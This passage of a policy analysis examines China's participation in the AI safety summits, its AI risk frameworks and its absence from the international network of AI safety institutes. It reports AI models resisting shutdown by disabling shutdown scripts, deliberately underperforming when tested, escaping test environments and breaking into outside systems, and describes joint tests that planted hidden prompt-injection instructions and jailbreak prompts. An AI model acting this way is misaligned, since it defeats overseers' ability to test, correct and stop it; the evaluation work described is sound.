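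Beijing does not appear to have explained why it stayed out. It may have found the text too demanding. The ministers recognised their growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries, and planned to share testing methods through AI safety institutes or similar bodies. Wasil and Durgin noted at the time, in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), that China had no safety institute and had not announced plans for one.

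China may also have objected to endorsing the second day of a summit whose first day it could not attend. That would fit its state media's complaints about Bletchley, but no Chinese official is known to have given this reason. The statement's references to human rights are a less likely explanation, because China had accepted similar language at Bletchley and the G20. A general refusal to discuss AI risk is even less likely, because Chinese and American officials had discussed it in Geneva a week earlier.

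The first of these explanations fits the text best. China had endorsed a statement that the danger existed, but not one that began to define the danger and involve outsiders in measuring it. This seriously limited what the invitation achieved, because governments were working out the exact content of an agreement on frontier risk without China.

The 27 governments made little further progress, even without China in the group. The statement from the next summit, in Paris, contained no thresholds for severe risk, which had been the most ambitious part of the Seoul plan.

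### The reversal in Paris

France renamed the third summit the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris in February 2025. This time China endorsed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reports that 58 countries, including China, France and India, joined the EU and the African Union Commission in calling for closer coordination on AI governance.

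China's endorsement reflected a change in the summit's subject, not a greater commitment to AI safety than Britain's. France added tracks on topics such as the future of work, innovation and culture, as *The Future of the AI Summit Series* explains, and its statement was mainly about making AI open, inclusive and ethical. These aims were close to those of China's own initiative, and China could endorse them without accepting outside evaluations or limits on dangerous models.

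The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. The new Trump administration warned against "excessive regulation". The British government said the text did not explain clearly enough how global governance would work in practice and did not deal properly with national security. Britain therefore objected partly because the statement had too little of what had made Bletchley distinctive.

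Chinese leaders were still talking about AI risk shortly before the Paris summit. One of China's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In Paris, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to AI safety institutes in other countries.

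The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration from the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries supported it, but it was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its measures were voluntary. The three governments were able to agree again partly because the summits had moved away from frontier risks, the subject of their first agreement at Bletchley.

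### The International AI Safety Report

China participated longer in the science report that the summit commissioned than in the negotiations on frontier risk. The British government told Parliament that the report would help build "a shared understanding of the capabilities and risks posed by frontier AI" (UK Parliament). Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version just before the Seoul summit and the first full version, the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025.

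China nominated Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to the panel of government-nominated experts that advised the writers. Two computer scientists from Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, were among the senior advisers. China was still among the roughly thirty countries and international organisations supporting the second full report when it appeared in February 2026. The United States had supported the first report but had since withdrawn its backing.

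This is the clearest case of a Bletchley agreement keeping China involved. Chinese and Western experts commented on the same drafts, and governments that disagreed about policy could at least use the same summary of the evidence. China had access to this work because it attended the summit. If Britain had left China out, Bengio could still have recruited Chinese scientists, but Beijing would have had less reason to nominate one.

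The report is weaker evidence that governments agreed about the risks. It described disagreements among researchers without settling them, including widely differing views on how likely people are to lose control of AI. A government could nominate an expert without accepting any particular finding or changing its policy.

### What Chinese companies promised

The Seoul summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Donelan described the commitments as "establishing thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", Landi reported. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit.

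Zhipu's signature in Seoul was a small advance on Bletchley, where no Chinese company had joined the testing statement. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent did not sign. The commitment was more specific than anything China's government had accepted, but signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit, and Zhipu had not done so.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made a separate set of AI safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that these promises used language similar to the Seoul commitments. In both sets, companies said they would:

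- use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, to find severe threats
- be open about what their frontier models can and cannot do
- create teams or other structures inside the company to keep the models secure

The similarity suggests that the Chinese companies or their advisers had studied the Seoul text. It is probably the most direct sign of the summits' influence on Chinese industry. But the shared promises that Carnegie lists do not include Donelan's central point, a level of danger at which a company would hold a model back. Carnegie hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments in Paris. Most of them instead had a domestic version, which foreign governments had no part in monitoring.

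The companies' practices also show signs of change. In 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance, and steps by the developer of the Kimi models to curb their use in cyberattacks. But when Concordia AI monitored frontier models in early 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

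### Three versions of a risk framework

Chinese government documents changed more than one would expect from the record of summit endorsements. The most useful ones come from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

The first sign of agreement came within months of Bletchley, when TC260 told providers in a 2024 standard for generative AI services to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about models able "to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", according to Wasil and Durgin's translation. Most of the standard still dealt with the content models produce for users. TC260's October 2023 draft had the same focus, so the warning may have been a late addition.

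In September 2024 the committee published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks with suggested responses. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), said this was the first time China had included an explicit scenario for a future loss of control. The committee could not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* judged that the framework gave substantial attention to frontier risks.

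Four months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul ministers' warning about models that copy themselves and evade oversight. Yet Chinese officials evidently took a similar danger seriously enough to include it in their own framework. Whether a government signed a summit statement is therefore a poor guide to what it believes. China may have agreed with much of the ministers' assessment of the risks but disliked the testing arrangements that came with it.

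The second version, released in September 2025, warned of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence and added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The concern about open-source models was notable because Wu had defended open release at Bletchley.

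The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September 2026. Its preface says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI and progress speeds up. The committee wanted people to watch whether AI's pace and direction might escape human prediction and control. It also called for work on shared rules for dealing with catastrophic risks, an idea close to the strongest language in the Bletchley Declaration.

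By then the committee was citing reported behaviour as well as future possibilities. Some models had refused to stop when told to and changed or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others had noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. In a few cases, models trying to improve their test scores had broken out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems.

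These documents are good evidence that official thinking changed, but weaker evidence about what companies must do, because the frameworks are only guidance. The third version still puts promoting innovation first. It also lists export controls by "individual countries" among the risks to the AI supply chain, so part of what China calls AI safety is protection from American policy. On international cooperation, the committee pointed to China's own organisation, WAICO.

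Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. The same issue reported that China's official white paper on arms control covered the use of AI with dual-use chemicals, but not how AI might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, two of the dangers that had most concerned the governments at Bletchley.

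China's rules for AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, have become more specific. In May 2026 its internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

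### Xi's words in 2026

Xi raised the risk of losing control of AI in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, called it his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI (DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*). That January, he had raised similar fears about future technologies in general at a meeting of the Communist Party's leadership.

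Arcesati was commenting on the Chinese term *shikong* ("losing control"). The security passage in the official English translation, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), uses more familiar wording. In it, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to ensure that AI is "always under human control".

Premier Li Qiang had said much the same thing at the conference a year earlier, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, and Wu had used the phrase at Bletchley. A Chinese government committee had used almost identical words in a set of ethical norms for AI in September 2021. By 2026, the speaker and the amount of attention he gave to the danger had changed.

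Its meaning is also uncertain. Arcesati noted that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought Xi was probably referring to AI systems that misbehave, but was not sure Chinese leaders shared foreign safety researchers' concern about models with the wrong goals. An essay published in the party's leading theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader worry about preserving human judgment and power.

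Xi's speech is therefore evidence that concern about frontier risk reached China's top leadership, but it does not show that Xi fears exactly the same risks as the governments that wrote the Seoul statement.

### How much did Bletchley cause?

The best argument for the summit's influence is that it gave AI safety more standing in China. Carnegie Endowment research (2025) on the origins of CnAISDA traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Senior figures from China's AI community later took part in international forums and statements, including Bletchley and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Carnegie concluded that this participation "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority". After November 2023, Chinese scientists who raised the subject could also point out that their government had endorsed a text on catastrophic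 harm.

This is plausible, and the first standard and framework did follow within a year. But Carnegie names Bletchley as one influence among several, and the scientists were concerned before the summit. In 2020, Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, warned that AI systems might harm people to defend their own survival. Wasil and Durgin include the warning in their collection of Chinese statements on extreme risk.

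Chinese scientists also asked for much more than the governments agreed to at Bletchley. The paper Andrew Yao co-authored in October 2023 called on large AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. That same month, Chinese and Western scientists met in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. They made a similar demand on spending and recommended "clear red lines". Developers would have to immediately shut down every copy of a system that crossed one, and would have to satisfy regulators that their most advanced models would not cross these lines before deploying them.

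The Bletchley Declaration contained nothing so strict. Chinese scientists published their statements just as governments were preparing to meet, and the summit gave them a reason to speak then and an audience of ministers. But it did not teach them to worry about frontier AI.

A second meeting of the dialogues, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signatories included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. These meetings did not depend on governments, so they could have continued without an official invitation to Bletchley.

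Official Chinese accounts attribute the country's AI safety framework to its own policy. The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) presents the document as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which announced the third version, describes the earlier versions in the same way. The public documents therefore do not directly confirm that Bletchley mattered, but they do not rule out foreign influence either, because a government has little reason to present its policy as the result of a British conference.

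Xi announced the initiative a month after Britain confirmed the invitation and two weeks before the summit. Beijing may have wanted a statement of its own before its minister spoke at Bletchley. If so, the summit influenced Chinese policy partly by giving China something to compete with. It is unclear from the available evidence whether China would have announced the initiative that autumn without the summit.

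The progress of Chinese AI explains much of the later change. Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in the DigiChina discussion that Chinese officials had treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while China's own models lagged behind. As those models approached the frontier, officials had more reason to take safety seriously and to show potential customers abroad that they did. This would explain why the strongest statements came in 2025 and 2026 rather than soon after the summit.

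Recent events also gave Beijing enough reason to strengthen its rules without any influence from Bletchley. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure.

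*The Future of the AI Summit Series* claims that the summits led "certain countries" to give AI governance a higher political priority, but does not name China among them. Its long list of co-authors includes several Chinese experts, so it is useful evidence that people on both sides valued the meetings. But many of the co-authors work on AI governance and had reason to want the series to continue.

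Bletchley probably helped give Zeng Yi, for example, an official international role, but it was not the source of his concern about AI. Before the summit in 2023, he was already warning that a future superintelligence might regard humans as humans regard ants. After the summit he became China's nominee to the science report's panel. In 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a study by a group of experts that included people from Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese state bodies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommended a global safety system centred on the UN.

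Observers disagree about how much such scientists influence the government. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said in 2025 that Chinese academics were debating AI governance intensely but that many of their discussions seemed to have little effect on policy. If that is right, the status Bletchley gave the scientists mattered less than Carnegie suggests.

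Chinese regulators would probably have written a framework on AI risk eventually, even if Britain had not invited China. The invitation may have made frontier risk a respectable subject in Beijing somewhat earlier.

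## Why the safety institutes cooperate without China

While Chinese regulators drew up their lists of frontier risks at home, the governments that had agreed on testing at Bletchley were learning to measure some of the same risks together, without China. They took the first formal step on 21 May 2024, at the leaders' session in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU shared an ambition to build "an international network among key partners".

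The leaders also suggested that members could track accidents, build tests and data sets together, and share information about models, including their abilities and risks. The leaders wanted to promote "appropriate research security practices", which usually means protecting research from theft and foreign interference. They did not say what a key partner was or how another country could become one.

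### Who belongs to the network

The eleven governments that signed the statement of intent, counting the EU as one, were the same eleven that had joined the testing statement. Six months later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco with nine of them as members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy were not members, although CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* had counted both as potential members because they had signed in Seoul. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* explained that the EU's delegation would represent them. The only other member was Kenya, which had been at Bletchley but had joined neither statement.

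Nine of the network's ten members had agreed on testing at Bletchley a year earlier. That overlap is too close to be chance, and the leaders in Seoul said they were building on the Bletchley testing session. In the testing statement, governments also planned to work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", according to the UK government. China had the capabilities, but the participants probably did not see its interests as aligned with theirs.

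However, the network's membership list cannot show why China is missing. The list would look the same if Washington had blocked China, if nobody had thought to invite it, or if Beijing had privately made clear that it was not interested. India, Brazil and most of the other countries at Bletchley are also outside the network, and few people would take that as proof that someone excluded them. Kenya's membership does show that a country could join without having signed either statement.

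### From San Francisco to Seoul

The United States hosted the network's launch in November 2024 and became its first chair. The event was partly a research meeting and partly a display of American leadership. According to a fact sheet from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, governments and charities committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-made content. Members also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible.

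In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), members planned to cooperate on research, testing and the interpretation of test results. They also promised to engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development", which, taken literally, includes China. But at the same event the US government announced a task force to test AI models for national security risks, partly to stop "adversaries from misusing American innovation". The US fact sheet does not name the adversaries, though China was an obvious candidate.

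The network kept the same members but changed its emphasis after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. His administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

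In 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as at the launch. (Britain had renamed its own institute too, replacing "Safety" with "Security".)

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is a useful but fairly basic guide for outside evaluators on how to choose an existing test, run it and have software grade the answers. It recommends, for example, checking a sample of the automatic grades against human judgments and watching for test questions that were in a model's training data. It does not cover red-teaming, AI agents, a model's tendency to misbehave, or experiments on whether AI helps people do things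 they otherwise could not. Those are the methods a government would most need to find out whether a model helps someone make a weapon or escapes human control. The network's members planned to work on agents next.

### Three joint tests

The institutes have learned the most about working together from three joint tests. They ran the tests mainly to improve their methods, so the results are weak evidence about whether any particular model is safe.

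In a November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from the American company Meta. They examined its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. NIST reported that small differences in method could affect the results. This is a serious problem for governments that want to rely on each other's tests, because two careful institutes could reach different conclusions about the same model.

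In February 2025 the network tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Members produced more than 6,000 translations from about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts in every language. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew each language then checked its judgments.

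Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Mandarin, Cantonese and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions anyway.

The February exercise also tested Mistral Large's hacking ability. Britain ran the tests with a public set of problems and an internal set from France, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Japan and South Korea translated problems to see whether this ability depended on the language. The members found that agreeing on prompts and software beforehand, which they had not fully done for the pilot, saved time and made the results easier to compare.

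The largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, and all the members except the United States took part. In the half that Singapore led, two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, again including Mandarin. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone private data or money (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The tools were simulated, so successful fraud caused no real harm.

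An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, and an innocent one by completing it without obeying the hidden instruction. The larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23 percent. Both did far worse than the models in the February test, which only had to answer questions. But the low scores do not measure only dangerous behaviour, because agents could also fail by refusing harmless work or, in some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly. The sample was small, and a few agents seemed to realise that the situation was not real.

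The AI judges were also unreliable. On average, one disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans.

Britain led the other half of the exercise, which tested hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that letting agents produce twice as much text per attempt barely increased their success. Faults in the test software affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities. An institute that missed such faults could wrongly conclude that a model was too weak to be dangerous.

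*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no published joint test after July 2025. It also found that the institutes leading each test ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agents, but there is no record of it, or of Canada, a much richer country, running a model in any of the exercises. A member can therefore contribute a lot without controlling the method. China has far more computing power than Kenya and could probably have played a larger part, but membership would not have guaranteed it much influence over how the network tests models.

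### What China and the members go without

Despite China's absence, its researchers have had access to some of this work. All three models in the first two exercises were open, so Chinese researchers could download them and repeat many of the tests. The network published the multilingual prompts online. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, used the British institute's testing software, Inspect, in its own study of frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

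The unpublished work is harder to replace. Members discuss what counts as a harmful answer, compare records of failed tests, and sometimes lend each other private material, as France did with its hacking problems. They also plan to share results from their national testing "as appropriate". If an institute found that a new model could help with a biological attack, it would probably warn other members privately before publishing anything, and China could not count on receiving that warning.

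However, joining the network would not have given China early access to American models, because companies arrange that access with individual governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). The US Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. None of the published joint tests identifies an unreleased model, and there is no sign that Kenya or Canada receives such models through the network. The most sensitive testing takes place in a much smaller group than the network's ten members.

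The members can test models in Chinese without China's help. Australia ran its own Mandarin tests in February 2025, and Canada wrote the Cantonese analysis. But they lack regular contact with the people who build and test Chinese models. That contact has become more valuable since the summit because Chinese researchers now do more of this work. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed that the two groups studied similar risks to the American and British institutes, and in similar ways.

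Governments can test an open Chinese model without Chinese help once the developer releases it. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had shaken financial markets that January. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The British government, also a member, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 by itself.

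Governments and businesses can use these evaluations to judge whether a model is risky to use. But the testers see the model only after its release, and cannot ask the developer to explain a strange result or to fix a fault before release. Beijing also has reason to distrust findings from a government that competes with its companies. The Asia Society calls American assessments of Chinese models "sometimes politicized", which could make CAISI an awkward partner for Chinese officials even though it has the most expertise. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. If CAISI does not resume publishing them, Chinese developers will be unable to check or answer its criticisms of their models.

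### China's counterpart

China had no official equivalent of the safety institutes until CnAISDA launched in February 2025. CnAISDA's website gives its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

CnAISDA is a network of eight institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
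- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are research institutes
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which both belong to the industry ministry

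Tsinghua is the centre of the group. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and that several of its leading figures are based there. They include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, also works at Tsinghua and has been the association's main public advocate. All three had long-standing contacts abroad, so they were a natural choice for a body whose main job was to talk to foreigners.

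The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris is close to the safety institutes' original concerns. It calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also calls for countries to share safety research and technical tools, and to build platforms for testing models together. It describes the UN as the main place for governments to consult each other, but also proposes that safety institutes organise discussion of common risks and share good practice. China's new association was therefore asking for much the same cooperation that the network already provided to its members.

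CnAISDA has little capacity to carry out such plans itself. Singer and colleagues found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget. The British institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff. Geopolitechs, whose author was in Paris for the summit, described CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. CnAISDA does not test models, although some of its members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory.

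CnAISDA's authority is also uncertain. An official from China's powerful economic planning agency has confirmed that the government supports it, but its exact place in the bureaucracy is unclear. It can speak for Chinese experts, but it probably cannot order Alibaba to submit a model for testing. CAISI cannot order American companies to do so either, since its arrangements with them are voluntary. The more important difference between the two is that CAISI has testers who regularly work with the leading companies, while CnAISDA does not appear to have such close relationships.

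CnAISDA's loose structure need not prevent it from joining the international network. Canada and France also spread their institutes' work across existing organisations, and both are members.

### Why China is absent

No public record shows that China applied to join the network or that the members formally refused it. DigiChina wrote in February 2025 that the "back story remains unclear", and listed some of the reasons observers were discussing in private. Much of the detailed research on China's side comes from Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, so several publications that seem to agree are not independent.

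There is good evidence that the members left China out at the beginning. The hosts did not invite it to the leaders' session in Seoul, where the idea of the network appeared in writing, and Elmgren and Guest reported that it was not invited to San Francisco. In September 2024 Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had said that the organisers were still deciding which scientists would attend. Some Chinese experts did take part in meetings in San Francisco, according to DigiChina, but not as representatives of a member government. Washington was apparently willing to hear from Chinese scientists without making China a member.

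More recent American statements suggest that China would face opposition if it tried to join now. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members may not share these American aims. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the same agreement among the members without mentioning authoritarian governments.

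Some members have been willing to work with Chinese organisations separately. The British institute met the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a city-level body, in October 2024, a month before the network's launch in San Francisco. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming. These contacts make it less likely that every member objected to China on principle, and more likely that the United States was the main obstacle. But no published document shows any member voting against China.

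A simpler explanation is that there was no Chinese institute to invite. According to DigiChina, this had at least partly kept China out of formal technical discussions. Foreign institutes had to guess which Chinese organisation could speak for the government, and several organisations wanted that role. Beijing and Shanghai each set up a local body in 2024, and both bodies seemed to be competing for national status.

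But the lack of an institute cannot have been decisive. Kenya and Australia had not established one by November 2024 either, and the United States still invited them. Foreign governments could also have found suitable Chinese organisations. In its October 2024 report *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, identified five promising ones, including CAICT for model testing and the TC260 committee for standards. Nor can the lack of an institute explain China's absence after CnAISDA appeared. China was still missing from the members' lists in December 2025 and after the 2026 meeting in Seoul.

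The network's attitude may have delayed the creation of a Chinese institute. Elmgren and Guest suggested that Beijing would find it embarrassing to copy a Western type of institution to join a Western-led group, and then be turned away. If Chinese officials expected a refusal, they had less reason to create an institute, and the lack of one made it easier for others to leave China out. Nobody has published evidence that officials reasoned this way, but it would explain why China waited even though prominent scientists were calling for an institute in mid-2024.

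Beijing's preference for other forums, above all the UN, is the weakest explanation for its absence in 2024. China attended both the Bletchley and Seoul summits, even though Western allies organised them and limited its role. Singer and colleagues saw the creation of CnAISDA as a sign that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN. The Chinese government helped to launch CnAISDA, whose main purpose was to talk to the institutes, so it probably wanted some contact with them.

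China's preference for other forums became a better explanation after July 2025, when it proposed its own organisation, WAICO. It now had a place to discuss standards and testing, and less reason to ask to join the network. Some people in the Chinese delegation at Paris already saw the network as an attempt to create "a de facto regulatory framework that excludes China", according to Geopolitechs. They may have exaggerated, since the network makes no rules and its tests aren't binding. But technical methods can become rules if governments or large customers start to require them.

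These reasons probably all contributed. The United States and its partners built the network from a group that had never included China, and China had no institute that could have pressed for a place. By the time it had one, the United States had become more openly hostile to Chinese influence and China was building an alternative. China might have been able to join in 2024 if the members had wanted it to, but joining would be much harder now.

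### Did inviting China cost any depth?

China's presence on the first day of the Bletchley summit does not seem to have delayed closer cooperation among the countries that were ready for it. The testing agreement came the day after the Declaration, the leaders in Seoul built on it six months later, and the network was running its first joint test within about a year. Bletchley therefore gives little support to the objection that a broad summit can hold back the countries that are ready to do more.

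The network's later difficulties came from a new American government and unreliable tests, and the institutes would have faced both even if Britain had left China out of Bletchley. The United States took no part in the largest test, and the Trump administration was less interested in AI safety than Biden's had been. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Testing was also difficult, as the disagreements between human and automatic judges showed.

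Inviting China may have made the testing group smaller, because it forced Britain to hold the most sensitive talks in a separate meeting that also left out countries such as India and Brazil. If only friendly governments had come to Bletchley, Britain might have offered all of them a part in the testing agreement. But most of the guests had few people able to test frontier models, and Sunak would probably have wanted a smaller meeting of leaders anyway. Kenya later joined the network without having been in that meeting, so other countries could have done the same.

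The main drawback was that the countries that agree on the danger do not all work together on testing for it. China was among those that recognised the risk of catastrophic harm, and it helped to oversee the science report, but it is not in the network that works out how to test for that harm. Two governments can therefore endorse the same warning without a shared way to tell whether it applies to a particular model. If a Chinese laboratory and the British institute tested the same model and got different results, they would have no established way to find out whether the model, the translation or the software caused the difference. The network's members are learning to resolve such disagreements among themselves.

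This split came from the decision to build the technical work around the second-day group and from what both sides did afterwards. Blaming the invitation would be unfair, because without it China would almost certainly still have been outside the testing group and might have been outside the wider agreement too.

Leaving China out of the technical work was easier to justify in 2023, when the most dangerous new models were likely to be American. The case for exclusion weakened as Chinese models improved and the network turned to methods it was publishing anyway. A Chinese expert could have helped with translations or the good-practice guide without seeing an unreleased model. Members could still have withheld their private test material and national security findings, as they already do to some extent from each other.

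The lack of working contact also makes direct talks between the United States and China harder. Both governments prepared for a new AI dialogue after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The Asia Society found that neither had an institution with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results, and that American officials, including those from CAISI, had not seriously engaged with China's AI safety researchers. It suggested starting with the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, since neither side wants such abilities to spread. Their testers would still have to agree on how to measure the danger, something the network's members have been practising together since 2024.

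## Did the invitation change trust between governments?

Some critics feared that inviting China would make Britain's allies trust it less, and some supporters hoped it would build a little trust with Beijing. Both kinds of trust are hard to observe. Governments seldom announce that they have stopped sharing intelligence with a partner, and governments that distrust each other may still talk because they fear what could happen if they didn't. The best evidence is what governments were willing to do together afterwards, especially when it put something valuable at risk.

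### Britain and its allies

Japan, the United States and the European Union had reportedly resisted China's attendance, but all three endorsed the Declaration alongside China, and they joined the testing statement the next day. But few allied leaders came in person. Two days before the summit, the G7 released its code of conduct and Biden issued an executive order on AI. According to the British Foreign Policy Group (BFPG, 2023), some observers saw this timing as dismissive of Britain's hopes for its own agreement.

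The timing may have reflected rivalry over who would lead on AI, but it is poor evidence of anger about China's invitation. The G7 began its talks in May and Biden's officials were already drafting the order in July, both before Britain confirmed that it would invite China.

On the summit's first day, Vice President Harris announced in London that the United States would create its own AI safety institute. Britain had wanted its institute to be a global hub, and the American one gave it a competitor but also a partner with close ties to the leading companies. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, the two governments made agreements on shared safety standards around the same time, and their cybersecurity agencies were likely to become involved too. On 27 November those agencies published joint guidelines on building AI systems securely. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed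 them, but China's did not.

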